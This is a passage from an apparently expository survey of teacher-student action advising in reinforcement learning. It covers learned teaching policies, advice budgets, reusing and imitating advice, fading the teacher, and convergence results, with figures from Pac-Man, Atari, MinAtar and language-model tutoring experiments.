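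With 7-feature students, for whom timing matters more, mistake correcting with a tuned threshold of 200 raised the score by 350 points. The best learned teacher raised it by 155, a statistically significant difference. When the student didn't announce its actions, Q-Teaching scored 46 points less than importance advising, but this difference wasn't significant. Neither was significantly better than no advice.

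The learned teachers spent their budgets far too early with these students. All of them ran out of advice by game 13, while mistake correcting lasted for 240 games. They should have learned to avoid this, since their inputs included both the remaining budget and the student's progress.

One likely reason is the way the teachers explored. Q-Teaching began by making half its decisions at random, and about half of those would have been decisions to advise. It would therefore have advised in at least a quarter of all states and used up 1,000 pieces of advice within a few games. A teacher that never has any advice left in game 100 can't learn how much advice helps there. The worst-action reward adds to the problem because it doesn't depend on the student. Under this reward, a teacher gains from saving advice only if later states are more important, even if the student's later mistakes are the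 ones most worth correcting.

Fachantidis and colleagues gave a different explanation for the version that uses the announced action. Its reward changes as the student changes, so they thought it needed longer training and better information about the student's progress than the episode number.

### The cost of training the teacher

Zimmer and colleagues' method required 500 sessions of 1,000 student games each, or 500,000 games in total. Q-Teaching sessions could stop once the budget ran out and lasted 18 to 42 games on average, or 9,000 to 21,000 games over 500 sessions.

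Hand-made rules don't need this training, but Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for theirs. Testing each threshold on 30 students, with 1,000 games per student, would take 300,000 games. By this estimate, Q-Teaching needs fewer games.

Both approaches, however, use a lot of advice. At 1,000 pieces per session, a learned teacher could give up to 500,000 pieces to practice students before advising the student it was meant to help. This makes sense if the teacher is a program that will go on to teach many students, but not if each piece takes a person's time, unless simulated advice and simulated students are close enough to the real ones.

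A learned teacher may also work well only with the kind of students it trained with. The same episode number, for example, can mark a later stage of learning for a fast learner than for a slow one. Fachantidis and colleagues expected the worst-action version to transfer best because its reward doesn't depend on the student's behavior, but they didn't test whether a teacher trained with one kind of student works with another.

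Later work has applied the same formulation more widely. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) treats the general task of improving a learning algorithm as a decision problem for a teacher, instead of using separate hand-made methods to choose a learner's data, objectives or rewards. Other researchers have trained teaching policies for teammates that advise one another.

### Learning when to intervene in 2026

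Many current systems still set the timing by hand. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the best moment for the teacher to take over was different in each of the three puzzles. The newer learned methods mostly supervise language models, and they avoid the problem of the teacher's reward in different ways.

*DICE* measured the gain from an intervention directly. A simulated student continued from the same moment in a mathematics lesson several times with the tutor's help and several times without it, and another model graded the student's progress as 1, 0.5 or 0. The value of the intervention is the average grade with help minus the average grade without it. By this measure, nearly half the recommended interventions in existing tutoring data had no benefit or did harm.

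They then trained a tutor on these data, weighting each intervention by its measured benefit so that useless ones had no influence. They also subtracted a fixed penalty of 0.25 from the log-probability of every intervention, so the tutor steps in only when an intervention's probability is at least 1.28 times that of silence.

In the main test, the tutor had 20 turns to guide a student through easy, medium and hard versions of a problem. Students solved all three in 56.4% of sessions, compared with 44.0% for the best existing tutor, and took 11.9 turns on average instead of about 15. Without the penalty for intervening, the figures were 53.2% and 13.0 turns, so the penalty contributed only a small part of the improvement. The penalty stays the same throughout the session, although saving a turn should become less valuable as the session nears its end.

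All these results come from one simulated student, a small language model. The measured benefit also covers only the student's next response, which may be a poor guide to learning. In the experiments by Teo and colleagues, interventions by language models helped moderately with the problem at hand but didn't reliably improve the student's ability to solve other problems.

*Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used hindsight instead of repeated simulations. Its system checks each action a coding agent proposes and lets it through, sends it back with a suggestion, or pauses to ask a person. Waiting for a visible failure would often be too late. In one set of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents, half had made the decisive mistake by step 7, but the first visible failure came only around step 16.

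During training, a large model saw how each recorded run had turned out and judged whether an intervention was justified. A much smaller model then learned to make the same judgments using only what was known before the action. This method avoids the need for practice students, but a recorded run shows only what happened after the choice that was made, so the training labels are informed opinions about the benefit of intervening. Human checkers rejected 25.3% of the interventions that a language model had proposed for the data.

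The results are more encouraging about transfer than the Pac-Man experiments could be. The same small models helped coding agents from different families, raising task completion by up to 14% on a set of 50 tasks and 10% on a set of 100. They were less reliable at classifying runs from another data set as safe or unsafe, with a balanced accuracy of 65% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The coding agents weren't learning, and the number of interventions had no fixed limit, so the experiment tested when to help with a task but not how to spend a teaching budget.

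A teacher can also learn while it works with its only student. In *When and What to Teach*, the system looks up similar tasks that the student failed earlier and checks how often the teacher solved them. If the success rate is too low, the system doesn't call the teacher. On one stream of 125 web tasks, this reduced calls from 87 to about 70 with no loss in the student's success. This method needs no practice students, but its rule predicts only whether the teacher will succeed, not how much the student will learn.

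## Can one piece of advice be used more than once?

In the standard protocol, the student follows each piece of advice once and then discards it. If it meets the same state in a later game, it can rely only on its own Q-values, so it may use more of the budget to ask for the same advice again. Once the budget runs out, it can't ask at all. Since 2020, researchers have looked for ways to let the student keep advice and follow it again without using more of the budget.

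Following a piece of advice once often teaches the student very little. Suppose an advised action ends the episode with a reward of 10, its Q-value starts at 0, and the step size is 0.001, as in the Mario experiments below. Following the advice once raises the Q-value to 0.01, and getting it to 5 takes about 690 repetitions. Chance can also hide the benefit of good advice. *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a football coach who tells a beginner where to aim. If the beginner misses through bad luck, he will probably try something else next time, even though the coach was right.

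A replay memory solves only part of this problem. It lets a deep-learning student learn from the advised step many times, but the student still has no advice to follow when a similar state comes up again.

### Storing the advised action

Zhu and colleagues had the student keep a list of advised states and the action it was told to take in each. They compared three rules for following a stored action again:

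- With QChange, the student reuses the action as long as each use raises its Q-value by more than a threshold η.
- With ReBudget, the student reuses the action up to L times in that state.
- With Decay, the student reuses the action with a probability that starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor ρ after every reuse. At ρ = 0.9, the probability is 48% after seven reuses.

If the student gets new advice in the same state, the new action replaces the old one and the count starts again.

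QChange is the only one of these rules that depends on how the advice turned out. With a reward of 10, a starting Q-value of 0 and a step size of one half, the Q-value rises by 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 over the first four uses. If η is 1, the student drops the advice after the fourth use, when it has largely learned the action's value. But if the Q-value starts too high, following good advice lowers it, and the student drops the advice immediately. The student also drops good advice whose reward comes much later, because the Q-value doesn't rise at first.

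The main test with a trained teacher used a version of Nintendo's Mario game with randomly generated levels. Students played 50,000 games with a budget of 50,000 pieces of advice, and Zhu and colleagues averaged the results over 30 runs. They added the reuse rules to an existing scheme in which both student and teacher decide when to use advice.

| Student | First game | Average over training | Last 100 games |
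|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | −413 | 1,286 | 1,516 |
| Advice followed once | −12 | 1,239 | 1,388 |
| QChange, η = 0 | 50 | 1,362 | 1,519 |
| ReBudget, 5 reuses | 722 | 1,538 | 1,662 |
| ReBudget, 100 reuses | 1,337 | 1,426 | 1,584 |
| Decay, ρ = 0.9 | 1,083 | 1,520 | 1,644 |
| Decay, ρ = 0.99 | 1,722 | 1,418 | 1,540 |

Students that followed each piece of advice only once ended up worse than students that got no advice. Reusing advice a few times per state gave the best results over all of training, while reusing it many times helped most in the first game and less later. ReBudget and Decay also used much less of the budget than the basic scheme, because a student that reuses advice doesn't need to ask for it again. Saving budget matters because all three rules stop when it runs out, and the student then learns alone.

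These scores come from the training games, so they include moves that the teacher chose. The high first-game scores therefore reflect the teacher's skill more than the student's. Half Field Offense, a simulated football game in which three learning players advised one another, provided a cleaner test because Zhu and colleagues switched off both advice and reuse for the evaluation games. By the end of training, the players scored in 74.1% of these games if they had trained without advice, 75.3% if they had followed each piece of advice once, and 79.1% if they had reused advice under Decay at ρ = 0.8. With Decay at ρ = 0.99, they scored in only 71.5%.

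The best setting also depended on the task. In Predator-Prey, where four learning agents try to surround a fifth, Decay worked best at ρ = 0.99. Teams using QChange took about 450 steps on average to catch the prey, compared with 388 for teams without advice.

More recent work stores answers from large language models, which are slow to query. *Cache-Efficient Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors* (2025) caches a model's guidance for reuse and adjusts the cache's settings according to how well the agent performs.

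### Imitating the teacher

A list of exact states, like a count of visits, is of little use when the states are images. In *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana instead trained a second network to predict the teacher's advice. The student asked for advice at every step until it had used up its budget of 10,000 requests, then trained this network on the advised states and actions. The student's own learning rule stayed the same, unlike in methods that train the student directly on recorded demonstrations.

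The network can produce an action for any state, including states unlike those the teacher advised on. To judge where its predictions were likely to be reliable, the student estimated the network's uncertainty by running it 100 times per state with dropout. The student followed the network only when this uncertainty was below 0.01 and the student would otherwise have explored at random. It did this in only about half of its episodes, to keep some variety in its experience.

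On three Atari games, each with 3 million training steps, the student reused advice between 67,000 and 105,000 times. The network's action matched the teacher's 54% of the time in Enduro, 68% in Pong and 85% in Freeway. Reuse helped even at 54%, probably because the alternative was a random action. In Enduro, the area under the learning curve was 27% higher than with early advising alone, although the final scores were close. In Pong, the final score rose from 6.7 to 13.4.

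### Advice Imitation and Reuse

*Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation*, by the same researchers, extends this method so that the imitation network also decides when to ask for advice. The extended method, Advice Imitation and Reuse (AIR), has three stages that run alongside one another during training.

1. In the collection stage, the student checks the network's uncertainty about the current state. If it is above a threshold τ and some budget remains, the student asks the teacher and stores the answer. Before the network's first training, the student asks without checking.
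2. In the imitation stage, the network trains on all the stored advice. This happens after every 2,500 new pieces, or after 50,000 steps if at least 1,250 new pieces have come in. The program then resets τ. It takes the stored states for which the network now predicts the teacher's action correctly, ranks them by uncertainty and sets τ at the 90th percentile.
3. In the reuse stage, the student follows the network wherever its uncertainty is below τ, but only in some episodes. The chance that an episode allows reuse is 50% at first and falls to 10% between steps 500,000 and 2 million.

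If the network correctly predicts the teacher's action in 8,000 stored states, for example, the 800 with the highest uncertainty will lie above τ. The student treats states with uncertainty above τ as unfamiliar and asks about them again. Setting τ this way avoids the trial runs that the earlier method needed to find its threshold of 0.01, and the reused actions were about as accurate.

Ilhan and colleagues tested AIR on five Atari games, with 25,000 pieces of advice in 5 million training steps. The table gives the average final score over three runs. In "random advising", the student asks for advice with a probability of one half at each step until the budget runs out.

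| Game | No advice | Early advising | Random advising | AIR | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,066 | 1,131 | 1,171 | 1,184 | 1,556 |
| Freeway | 32.0 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 28.8 |
| Pong | 0.95 | 3.73 | 11.48 | 11.81 | 12 |
| Q\*bert | 3,155 | 2,278 | 2,529 | 3,814 | 3,705 |
| Seaquest | 4,496 | 6,538 | 5,033 | 8,614 | 8,178 |

Across the games and versions of the method, 70% to 95% of reused actions matched the teacher's choice. With AIR, the student followed the imitation network on 5% to 18% of all steps, which comes to 10 to 36 reuses per piece of advice.

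The benefit was clearest in Q\*bert, where the student did worse with early advising than with no advice, but slightly better than its teacher with AIR. Most of the improvement came from allowing advice to be reused for longer and outside the random exploration steps. That change alone raised the score from 2,359 to 3,764, while using the network to determine when to request advice added only another 50 points.

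Three runs are too few to support small differences, and the Pong results show that even large ones can be unreliable. In Pong, random advising scored almost as well as AIR and far above early advising. Random advising asks at half of the steps, so it spreads the budget over about 50,000 steps instead of 25,000, or 1% of training instead of 0.5%. That seems too small a change to triple the score. The method from the first paper also scored 13.4 in Pong in its original test but only 9.4 in this one, despite more advice and longer training. The game settings were not identical, but chance may explain much of the gap.

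### Separate signals for asking and reusing

With AIR, the student requests advice in states the teacher hasn't covered, even if it already plays well there. Sahir and colleagues tried to avoid these unnecessary requests with two measures of uncertainty. The student requests advice when the uncertainty in its own Q-values is high. If it gets no advice, it follows the imitation network where that network's uncertainty is low, and otherwise it acts on its own.

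They compared this dual method with AIR on the same five games and the same budget, with ten runs instead of three. They also shortened the period of random exploration, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The table shows average scores over all of training.

| Game | No advice | Early advising | AIR | Dual uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 770 | 819 | 832 | 822 |
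| Freeway | 20.4 | 21.9 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| Pong | −7.1 | −3.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Q\*bert | 1,463 | 780 | 1,163 | 1,200 |
| Seaquest | 2,382 | 3,740 | 4,006 | 4,047 |

Sahir and colleagues expected the dual method to do better than AIR, but none of the differences was statistically significant. One possible reason is that the dual method requests advice without first checking the imitation network. When the student is uncertain, it uses up a piece of advice even if the network could already supply the teacher's answer.

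The results do support reuse itself. In Freeway and Pong, both reuse methods performed significantly better over all of training than every method without reuse. With reuse, the large gap between early and random advising in Pong also shrank. Their final scores were 8.0 and 9.1, a difference well within the margin of error.

The Q\*bert results were less favorable to reuse than the three-run results suggested. Both reuse methods finished well ahead, at about 3,500 and 3,650 compared with 2,680 for no advice. But in the middle third of training, their students scored only 610 and 660, while students without advice scored 1,709. Early advising caused a similar slump without any reuse, so the slump seems to come from the advice itself rather than from reusing it.

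### Repeating a mistake

A student that stores advice for reuse will also reuse any bad advice. Suppose a teacher gives wrong advice at random 5% of the time. A student that asks on every visit to a state gets a wrong answer on about one visit in 20. If it stores the first answer and reuses it instead, then in about one state in 20 it will be wrong on every visit. The overall error rate is the same, but correct answers no longer make up for wrong ones in the same state.

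In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) tested stored advice in Mountain Car. They divided the task into 400 states and simulated an advisor that was available on 47% of steps and right 95% of the time, figures taken from an earlier trial with people. A student that always followed its stored advice learned quickly at first. But as it collected more wrong suggestions, the car could no longer build up enough speed to climb the hill and complete the task.

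The remedy was to rely on stored advice less over time. Another student at first followed stored advice 80% of the time and its own policy otherwise, and the probability of following advice fell by 5% each episode. It learned almost as fast as a student with a perfect advisor. It received only 255 suggestions on average, of which about 13 would have been wrong. A student that discarded its advice received 134,590 suggestions and still learned more slowly. Part of this difference came from the experiment's design, because the advisor never advised a student with a memory twice in the same state. Storing advice did more harm than good when the advisor was right only 47% of the time.

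ReBudget and Decay also work by limiting repetition. Neither checks whether the advice was good, so both repeat bad advice as often as good advice. QChange can drop a bad suggestion after one use, but its results show that advice is hard to judge from a single outcome.

The imitation methods can also reproduce a teacher's mistakes with high confidence. The network's uncertainty is low when a state resembles those the teacher advised on, whether or not the advice was right. The accuracy figures don't account for these mistakes either, because they compare the network's actions with the teacher's rather than with the best ones.

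The first imitation method reduced the risk by replacing only random actions. Ilhan and colleagues worried that overriding the student's own choices would stop it from correcting its Q-values, because a student that never takes an action it overrates won't discover the error. AIR dropped this restriction and performed better, perhaps because the student still acted for itself in at least half of its episodes. But AIR never deletes old advice from its training data, so if the teacher improved, its earlier advice would still affect the network.

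### Grouping similar states

Another approach sorts states into groups and stores one answer for each group. *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2021) uses k-means, a standard method that groups states with similar numerical values. When the student has no new advice, it finds its current state's group and may reuse an action advised there. As in Mountain Car, the chance of reuse starts at 80% and falls over time.

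In Cart-Pole, where the student balances a pole on a moving cart, students with this memory reached their best performance about 100 episodes sooner than students that discarded their advice. In a simulated robot navigation task, they were only slightly faster. Both kinds of student received advice on about 47% of steps, so the method made the advice more useful without reducing the amount.

The groups were very coarse, with three for Cart-Pole and four for the robot, whose states were 64 × 64-pixel color images. A pole leaning slightly left and one leaning slightly right need opposite pushes but can easily fall into the same group. Nguyen and colleagues recognized that the method's memory was useful only over a few steps, and that keeping advice for longer with so few groups would lead to many wrong actions.

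A 2026 version, *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, replaces the groups with a trained encoder network. The encoder turns the last 16 states into a list of numbers, called a latent representation, which tends to be similar for situations where the teacher acts in similar ways. To reuse advice, the student takes the five best matches among stored situations above a similarity threshold. It then follows the majority advice, or the average if actions are continuous.

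Averaging can produce an action that nobody advised. In the Inverted Pendulum task, forces range from −3 to 3, and averaging a full push left with a full push right gives no push. The student therefore reuses advice only if the matching actions are close enough to one another.

Exact matching led to only 18 reuses of advice in Cart-Pole and none in Ant, where the student controls a four-legged robot. In Cart-Pole, the encoder reused advice about 28,000 times and the k-means method about 6,000 times. In Ant, the encoder reused it about 120,000 to 127,000 times and k-means about 142,000 times. Students with the encoder learned faster early on in both tasks, even though they reused less advice in Ant, which suggests that the quality of the matches matters as well as the number of reuses.

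The early advantage didn't always last. In Inverted Pendulum, poorly matched advice lowered the student's later rewards. In Ant, a looser similarity threshold gave a faster start but kept the student from settling on a good policy. The method also remained sensitive to a drop in the advisor's accuracy from 100% to 90%, because the encoder doesn't check the advice itself.

The comparison with k-means is not entirely fair under a fixed budget, because the encoder trains in advance on records of the teacher's play, which are not counted as advice. The 2026 paper acknowledges that this extra data may account for some of the improvement. If a teacher can supply such records freely, the student could also use them to imitate the teacher directly.

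### Stating when the advice applies

All these methods rely on a guess about which other states a suggestion fits. A teacher can remove the need to guess by stating when the advice applies. Bignold and colleagues also tested advice given as rules, such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right". Two rules can cover every state in Mountain Car: accelerate right if the car is moving right, and otherwise accelerate left. Students learned about as well from rules as from advice on individual states, with far fewer interactions.

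Rules also make some mistakes easier to correct. When the advisor disagrees with an old rule's action, the program shows how the current state differs from the one in which the advisor gave that rule. The advisor can then add an exception without knowing all the other rules. But the student still needs to rely on rules less over time. When the advisor knew only the few states at the bottom of the valley, students ended up with a worse policy than those without advice. Bignold and colleagues thought the likely cause was that the probability of reuse fell too slowly.

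A program can supply the conditions automatically. In *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the teacher first converts its policy into a decision tree, a series of tests that ends in an action. It sends the tests that led to the action with each piece of advice. The student stores them and gradually rebuilds the teacher's tree, which it can then apply in other states that pass the same tests. This takes a program little computation, but a person needs more time to work out a rule than to name one action, so counting a rule and an action each as one piece of advice understates the time a person spends giving rules.

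## How do learning gains change as the budget grows?

Reusing advice gives a student more help from the same budget, but raising the budget is simpler. Most researchers tested only one budget per task, so there is little direct evidence of how much a larger one improves learning. The table shows the share of training that several budgets could cover if the student followed each piece of advice once. MinAtar is the set of five simplified Atari games in which Ilhan and colleagues tested advice novelty.

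| Task | Advice budget | Training steps | Share of training | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Atari games | 25,000 | 5 million | 0.5% | Sahir and colleagues, among others |
| Pong | 10,000 | 3 million | 0.33% | Da Silva and colleagues |
| MinAtar | 50,000 or 250,000 | 1.5 million | 3.3% or 16.7% | Ilhan and colleagues |
| GridWorld | 5,000 or 50,000 | 100,000 | 5% or 50% | Ilhan and colleagues |

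Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man budget was even smaller, averaging one piece of advice per game. If a game lasted about 800 steps, as seems to have been the case in the experiments by Amir and colleagues, the budget covered roughly 0.1% of training steps.

### Why the shares don't form one curve

The gains from advice at these budget shares don't belong on a single curve, partly because the shares depend on how long researchers choose to train. If the MinAtar students had trained for ten times as long, a budget of 250,000 would have been 1.7% of training instead of 16.7%, with the same teaching. Reuse also lets students follow advice on more steps than the budget covers. With AIR, a budget of 0.5% led students to follow the imitated teacher on 5% to 18% of all steps.

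The task can matter more than the size of the budget. In Q\*bert, early advising did harm with a budget of only 0.5%. *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also found that early advising did harm in this game, reducing the area under the learning curve from 0.27 without advice to 0.20. In the MinAtar game Asterix, early advising with a budget of 3.3% doubled the student's final score.

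Results can differ even for the same game and budget. In GridWorld with 5,000 pieces of advice, Ilhan and colleagues found random advising no better than no advice, but in the 2023 paper it raised the area from 0.07 to 0.68. The reason may be how the students explored. Ilhan and colleagues' students explored through noise in their networks' weights, while those in the 2023 paper took random actions at a rate that fell from 100% to 1% over the first 5,000 steps. Neither paper tested this explanation.

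### GridWorld with ten times the advice

The best evidence comes from changing only the budget, as Ilhan and colleagues did in GridWorld and MinAtar. They tuned each method's threshold for the smaller budget and used the same threshold for the larger one.

In GridWorld, early advising worked reasonably well with a budget of 5,000 pieces of advice, but the student's performance collapsed when the budget was 50,000. An early-advising student always uses its whole budget, so the student with the larger budget chose none of its own actions during the first half of training.

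Students that asked for advice based on uncertainty or novelty handled the larger budget much better, mainly because they left much of it unused. Those using ordinary novelty used the least advice but scored lower than those using advice novelty, who did better with a budget of 50,000 pieces of advice than with 5,000. Students using advice novelty also used more advice than those using uncertainty and still got better results, so stopping sooner can't be the only reason for their success.

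Increasing the budget tenfold helped the random-advising student but badly hurt the early-advising student, because they spread the advice differently. Random advising was useless with 5,000 pieces of advice and gave a modest benefit with 50,000. It asks for advice on half of all steps, so the small budget lasts for only 10,000 steps, while the large one lasts for the whole run. The early-advising student received all 50,000 pieces in one block.

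### MinAtar with five times the advice

The table gives results for two of the five MinAtar games. Each pair of numbers shows the results with 50,000 and then 250,000 pieces of advice. The area is in thousands.

| Method | Asterix: final score | Asterix: area | Breakout: final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 11.3 | 11.0 | 54.1 |
| Early advising | 23.7 → 22.2 | 24.2 → 18.5 | 59.8 → 67.2 |
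| Ordinary novelty | 24.3 → 23.7 | 25.0 → 19.2 | 92.1 → 89.0 |
| Advice novelty | 24.3 → 23.2 | 24.4 → 18.7 | 97.2 → 98.6 |

In Asterix, increasing the budget fivefold barely changed the final scores but made learning much slower. With early advising, the gain over no advice in area under the learning curve fell from about 13,200 to 7,400.

A rough calculation suggests why. The student requests advice in the same pattern with either budget but stops sooner with the smaller one, so the two early-advising students differ only in 200,000 extra advised steps. Ilhan and colleagues tested the students every 1,000 steps. If the extra steps had only postponed learning, the student would have missed about 200 tests at its final level of around 23.7, a loss of some 4,700 in area. The actual loss was about 5,750, so the extra advice seems to have done no good or slight harm.

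The results differed in Breakout. With the larger budget, random advising improved from 86.8 to 99.8 and uncertainty-based asking from 86.7 to 102.4, while the two novelty methods hardly changed. Early advising was far behind at both budgets, and its apparent improvement is unreliable because its scores varied by about 20 points from run to run. Ilhan and colleagues' explanation was that the game continues without input for a while after the paddle hits the ball, so the teacher may repeatedly advise the student to stand still when a few random moves would give it more varied experience.

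In Freeway and Space Invaders, as in Asterix, final scores stayed about as high with the larger budget, but learning slowed sharply. Seaquest is the hardest game to interpret because the methods' ranking kept changing during training, and Ilhan and colleagues couldn't say why. Over all five games, advice novelty had the best final scores at both budgets, but the runner-up changed from ordinary novelty at 50,000 pieces of advice to random advising at 250,000. There were few runs, eight according to the paper's text and five according to its table, so small differences between methods mean little.

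These students' rules for asking did not depend on how much advice was left, so a larger budget only let them keep asking by the same rule. A learned teaching policy is meant to solve this problem.

### Do the returns diminish?

The 2023 paper also tested budgets of 5,000, 15,000, 25,000 and 35,000 pieces of advice in the full Atari versions of Freeway and Q\*bert. In its method, A7, the student decides when to ask for advice by comparing the current state's features with those of earlier states. The student also imitates and reuses the advice, and receives a bonus reward for following it.

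A7 improved substantially as the budget grew from 5,000 to 25,000 pieces of advice, but more advice added very little beyond 15,000 in Freeway and 25,000 in Q\*bert. AIR hardly improved over the same budgets. According to the paper, this is because AIR asks for advice in very similar states, so later answers repeat what the student already has. If so, returns diminish sooner when the student chooses poorly which states to ask about. A7's bonus reward complicates the comparison because it gives the student an extra incentive to learn from each answer.

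These results support diminishing returns in two games, but they don't show that the pattern is general. No study has followed a single task from too little advice to too much. The largest budget in the Atari comparison was 0.7% of training, well below the smallest in the MinAtar comparison, 3.3%, and the two used different games and students.

There is no sign of a universal minimum budget either. In StarCraft, 50 pieces of advice were enough for every advising rule to beat learning without advice. In GridWorld, 5,000 pieces were plenty for early advising but too few for random advising. The smallest budget that helps depends on how long a run of good actions the task requires and whether the advising method can produce such a run.

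### Why more advice can slow learning

Shihab and colleagues' proof that a larger budget never hurts doesn't cover a student that is still learning. Whenever such a student follows advice, it doesn't try its own choice. Ilhan and colleagues attributed the GridWorld collapse to this lack of practice.

Suppose in some state the advised action is worth 10, and the student's network wrongly rates the alternative at 12. Following the advice a thousand times gives the student an accurate value for the advised action but no direct evidence about the alternative, while trying the alternative once would have exposed the error. As soon as the advice stops, the student takes the worse action.

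Torrey and Taylor's experiments used pessimistic starting values, which made such errors less likely because an untried action began with a low value. A neural network offers less protection because its estimate for an untried action depends partly on what it has learned about other states and actions, and may be too high. This could be one reason over-advising appeared with deep-learning students and not in the 2013 experiments, although the 2013 budgets were also far smaller.

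A replay memory can make the problem worse. The GridWorld students stored their latest 10,000 steps, started learning after 1,000 steps and updated their networks every second step. With early advising and a budget of 5,000, the student made about 2,000 updates using only advised steps before its own choices entered the memory. With a budget of 50,000, it made about 24,500 such updates, half of the updates in the entire run.

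Advice also changes which states the student sees. A good teacher in Pac-Man keeps the student away from ghosts, so the student rarely learns what to do when cornered. After the advice ends, its first few mistakes lead it into these situations. Random advising avoids some of this problem because the student's own moves keep taking it off the teacher's path while advice is still available. Ilhan and colleagues gave a similar reason for why random advising did well with the larger MinAtar budget. They concluded that although deep Q-learning can in principle learn from anyone's actions, the student still needs enough experience of its own.

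### Fading the teacher out

If a long block of advice leaves the student unprepared, one remedy is to withdraw the teacher gradually. AIR does this for reused advice by allowing it in fewer and fewer episodes. In Zhang and colleagues' WebShop experiments, language-model students did better on the schedule that gave the teacher fewer turns.

In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a student to change lanes on a simulated motorway, with a teacher trained on a simpler driving task. They faded the teacher out at a rate that depended on the student's progress, because they thought that relying too much on the teacher could limit the student's final performance.

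At each step, the program calculates a safety cost between 0 and 1, which rises as the car gets too close to other vehicles. If the cost exceeds a threshold τ, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. After every 4,000 steps, the program adjusts the threshold:

τ ← τ + 0.5 · (r\* − r)

Here r is the recent share of steps on which the teacher drove, and r\* is a reference share, such as 5%. The program also keeps τ between 0 and a fixed maximum. If the teacher has been driving on 25% of steps, τ falls by 0.1 and the teacher takes over more readily. If its share has dropped to 3%, τ rises by 0.01 and the student gets more freedom. Once the student drives safely enough that the teacher's share falls below 5%, τ keeps rising and the teacher withdraws further, so the rule doesn't hold the share at 5%.

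In medium traffic, the student crashed in 1% of test episodes after training with this rule and in 6% after training with a fixed intervention setting. It also drove faster, at 21.8 metres per second compared with 19.3. The average reward hardly differed, at 47.3 and 47.0, so the evidence for fading is much stronger on safety than on reward. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from withdrawing the teacher over time and how much came from responding to the student's safety.

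The teacher in this experiment earned a reward of only 30.4 when it drove alone. Huang and colleagues proved that the more effectively the teacher intervenes, the closer the pair's combined performance must stay to the teacher's own. This helps while the student is a beginner but limits it once it could outperform the teacher.

Reference shares of 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.1% all led to low safety costs, and 5% gave the highest reward. The share controls when the teacher withdraws but doesn't limit its total number of actions. Besides following advice, the student also learned from the teacher by losing reward for actions the teacher considered unlikely.

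### Why advice can't hurt in the long run

Over-advising seems to conflict with an older theoretical result. Zhan and Taylor (2015), in *Online Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning Domains*, proved that a finite amount of advice, however bad, doesn't stop a student from eventually learning the optimal Q-values. For Q-learning with a table of values, the proof assumes that:

- the task has a finite number of states and actions, and its rewards are bounded
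- the student tries every action in every state infinitely often
- the step sizes for each state and action add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number

Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet the last condition. Their sum is large enough to correct any starting error, but they shrink fast enough for the effects of chance to fade.

A finite budget covers only finitely many of the student's infinitely many steps, so all the conditions for convergence still hold after the last piece of advice. The Q-values at that moment serve as new starting values, and Q-learning converges from any starting values. Even unlimited advice would not prevent convergence if the student still tried every action in every state infinitely often.

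Zhan and Taylor extended the result to Sarsa, provided that the student's exploration fades in the right way. They also covered students that estimate Q-values as a weighted sum of features, under stricter conditions on the features and the student's exploration. Under the same result, finite advice can't improve the student's eventual performance either.

Experiments tested this with 1,000 pieces of advice in two tasks, Pac-Man and a chain of 50 states that the student had to walk along, losing one point per step. The bad teacher recommended the worst available action.

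| Teacher | Chain: final score | Chain: total | Pac-Man: final score | Pac-Man: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | −54.0 | −29,007 | 3,747 | 341,791 |
| Random | −54.6 | −41,671 | 3,650 | 313,151 |
| Bad | −54.3 | −43,965 | 3,775 | 307,926 |
| None | −54.1 | −42,355 | 3,767 | 318,073 |

The totals, which reflect how fast the students learned, depended on the teacher, but the final scores were nearly the same. One exception was in Pac-Man, where the random teacher's students finished 117 points below those without advice. Judging by the spread of scores over 30 runs, this gap is about three times its standard error and probably isn't due to chance. Zhan and Taylor also used fixed step sizes, which don't meet the theorem's conditions, so the experiments illustrate the result more than they test it.

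The theorem is consistent with the GridWorld collapse because it sets no limit on how long recovery takes. With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, an action's Q-value is the plain average of all the student's estimates for it. Suppose the first 1,000 estimates were 10 points too low, perhaps because the student hadn't yet learned the values of the states that followed. After 1,000 correct estimates, the average is still 5 points too low, and it takes 9,000 correct estimates in total to reduce the error to 1 point. The error eventually approaches zero, but a training run can easily end before it gets close.

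The theorem also assumes a fixed budget and unlimited training, so advice becomes a vanishing share of the student's experience. In GridWorld, the larger budget covered half of the student's experience, and the student had only 50,000 steps to recover. Even if it had recovered fully, the delay would have reduced the area under its learning curve.

The proof also doesn't cover deep networks, which can settle on a poor policy and stay there for a long time. Zhan and Taylor's argument that advice can't improve eventual performance treats a student as converged once its Q-values have almost stopped changing. In GridWorld, students that had settled on a poor policy before the teacher arrived still improved when they used advice novelty to decide when to ask for advice. Small updates alone therefore don't show that a teacher can no longer help a student.

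## What if the teacher is flawed or sees the task differently?

Even when bad advice does no lasting harm, it can waste the budget and slow learning for a long time. Most of the teachers discussed so far were well-trained agents that saw the task as their students did. When a teacher is flawed or sees the task differently, the choice of advising rule matters more, and the student may need to decide whether to follow the advice.

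### Teachers and students with different features

Torrey and Taylor expected the hardest case to be a teacher and student that use different features to represent Pac-Man. Agents with 16 features level off at about 2,600 points a game and agents with 7 features at about 3,800, so they paired a 16-feature teacher with a 7-feature student and vice versa.

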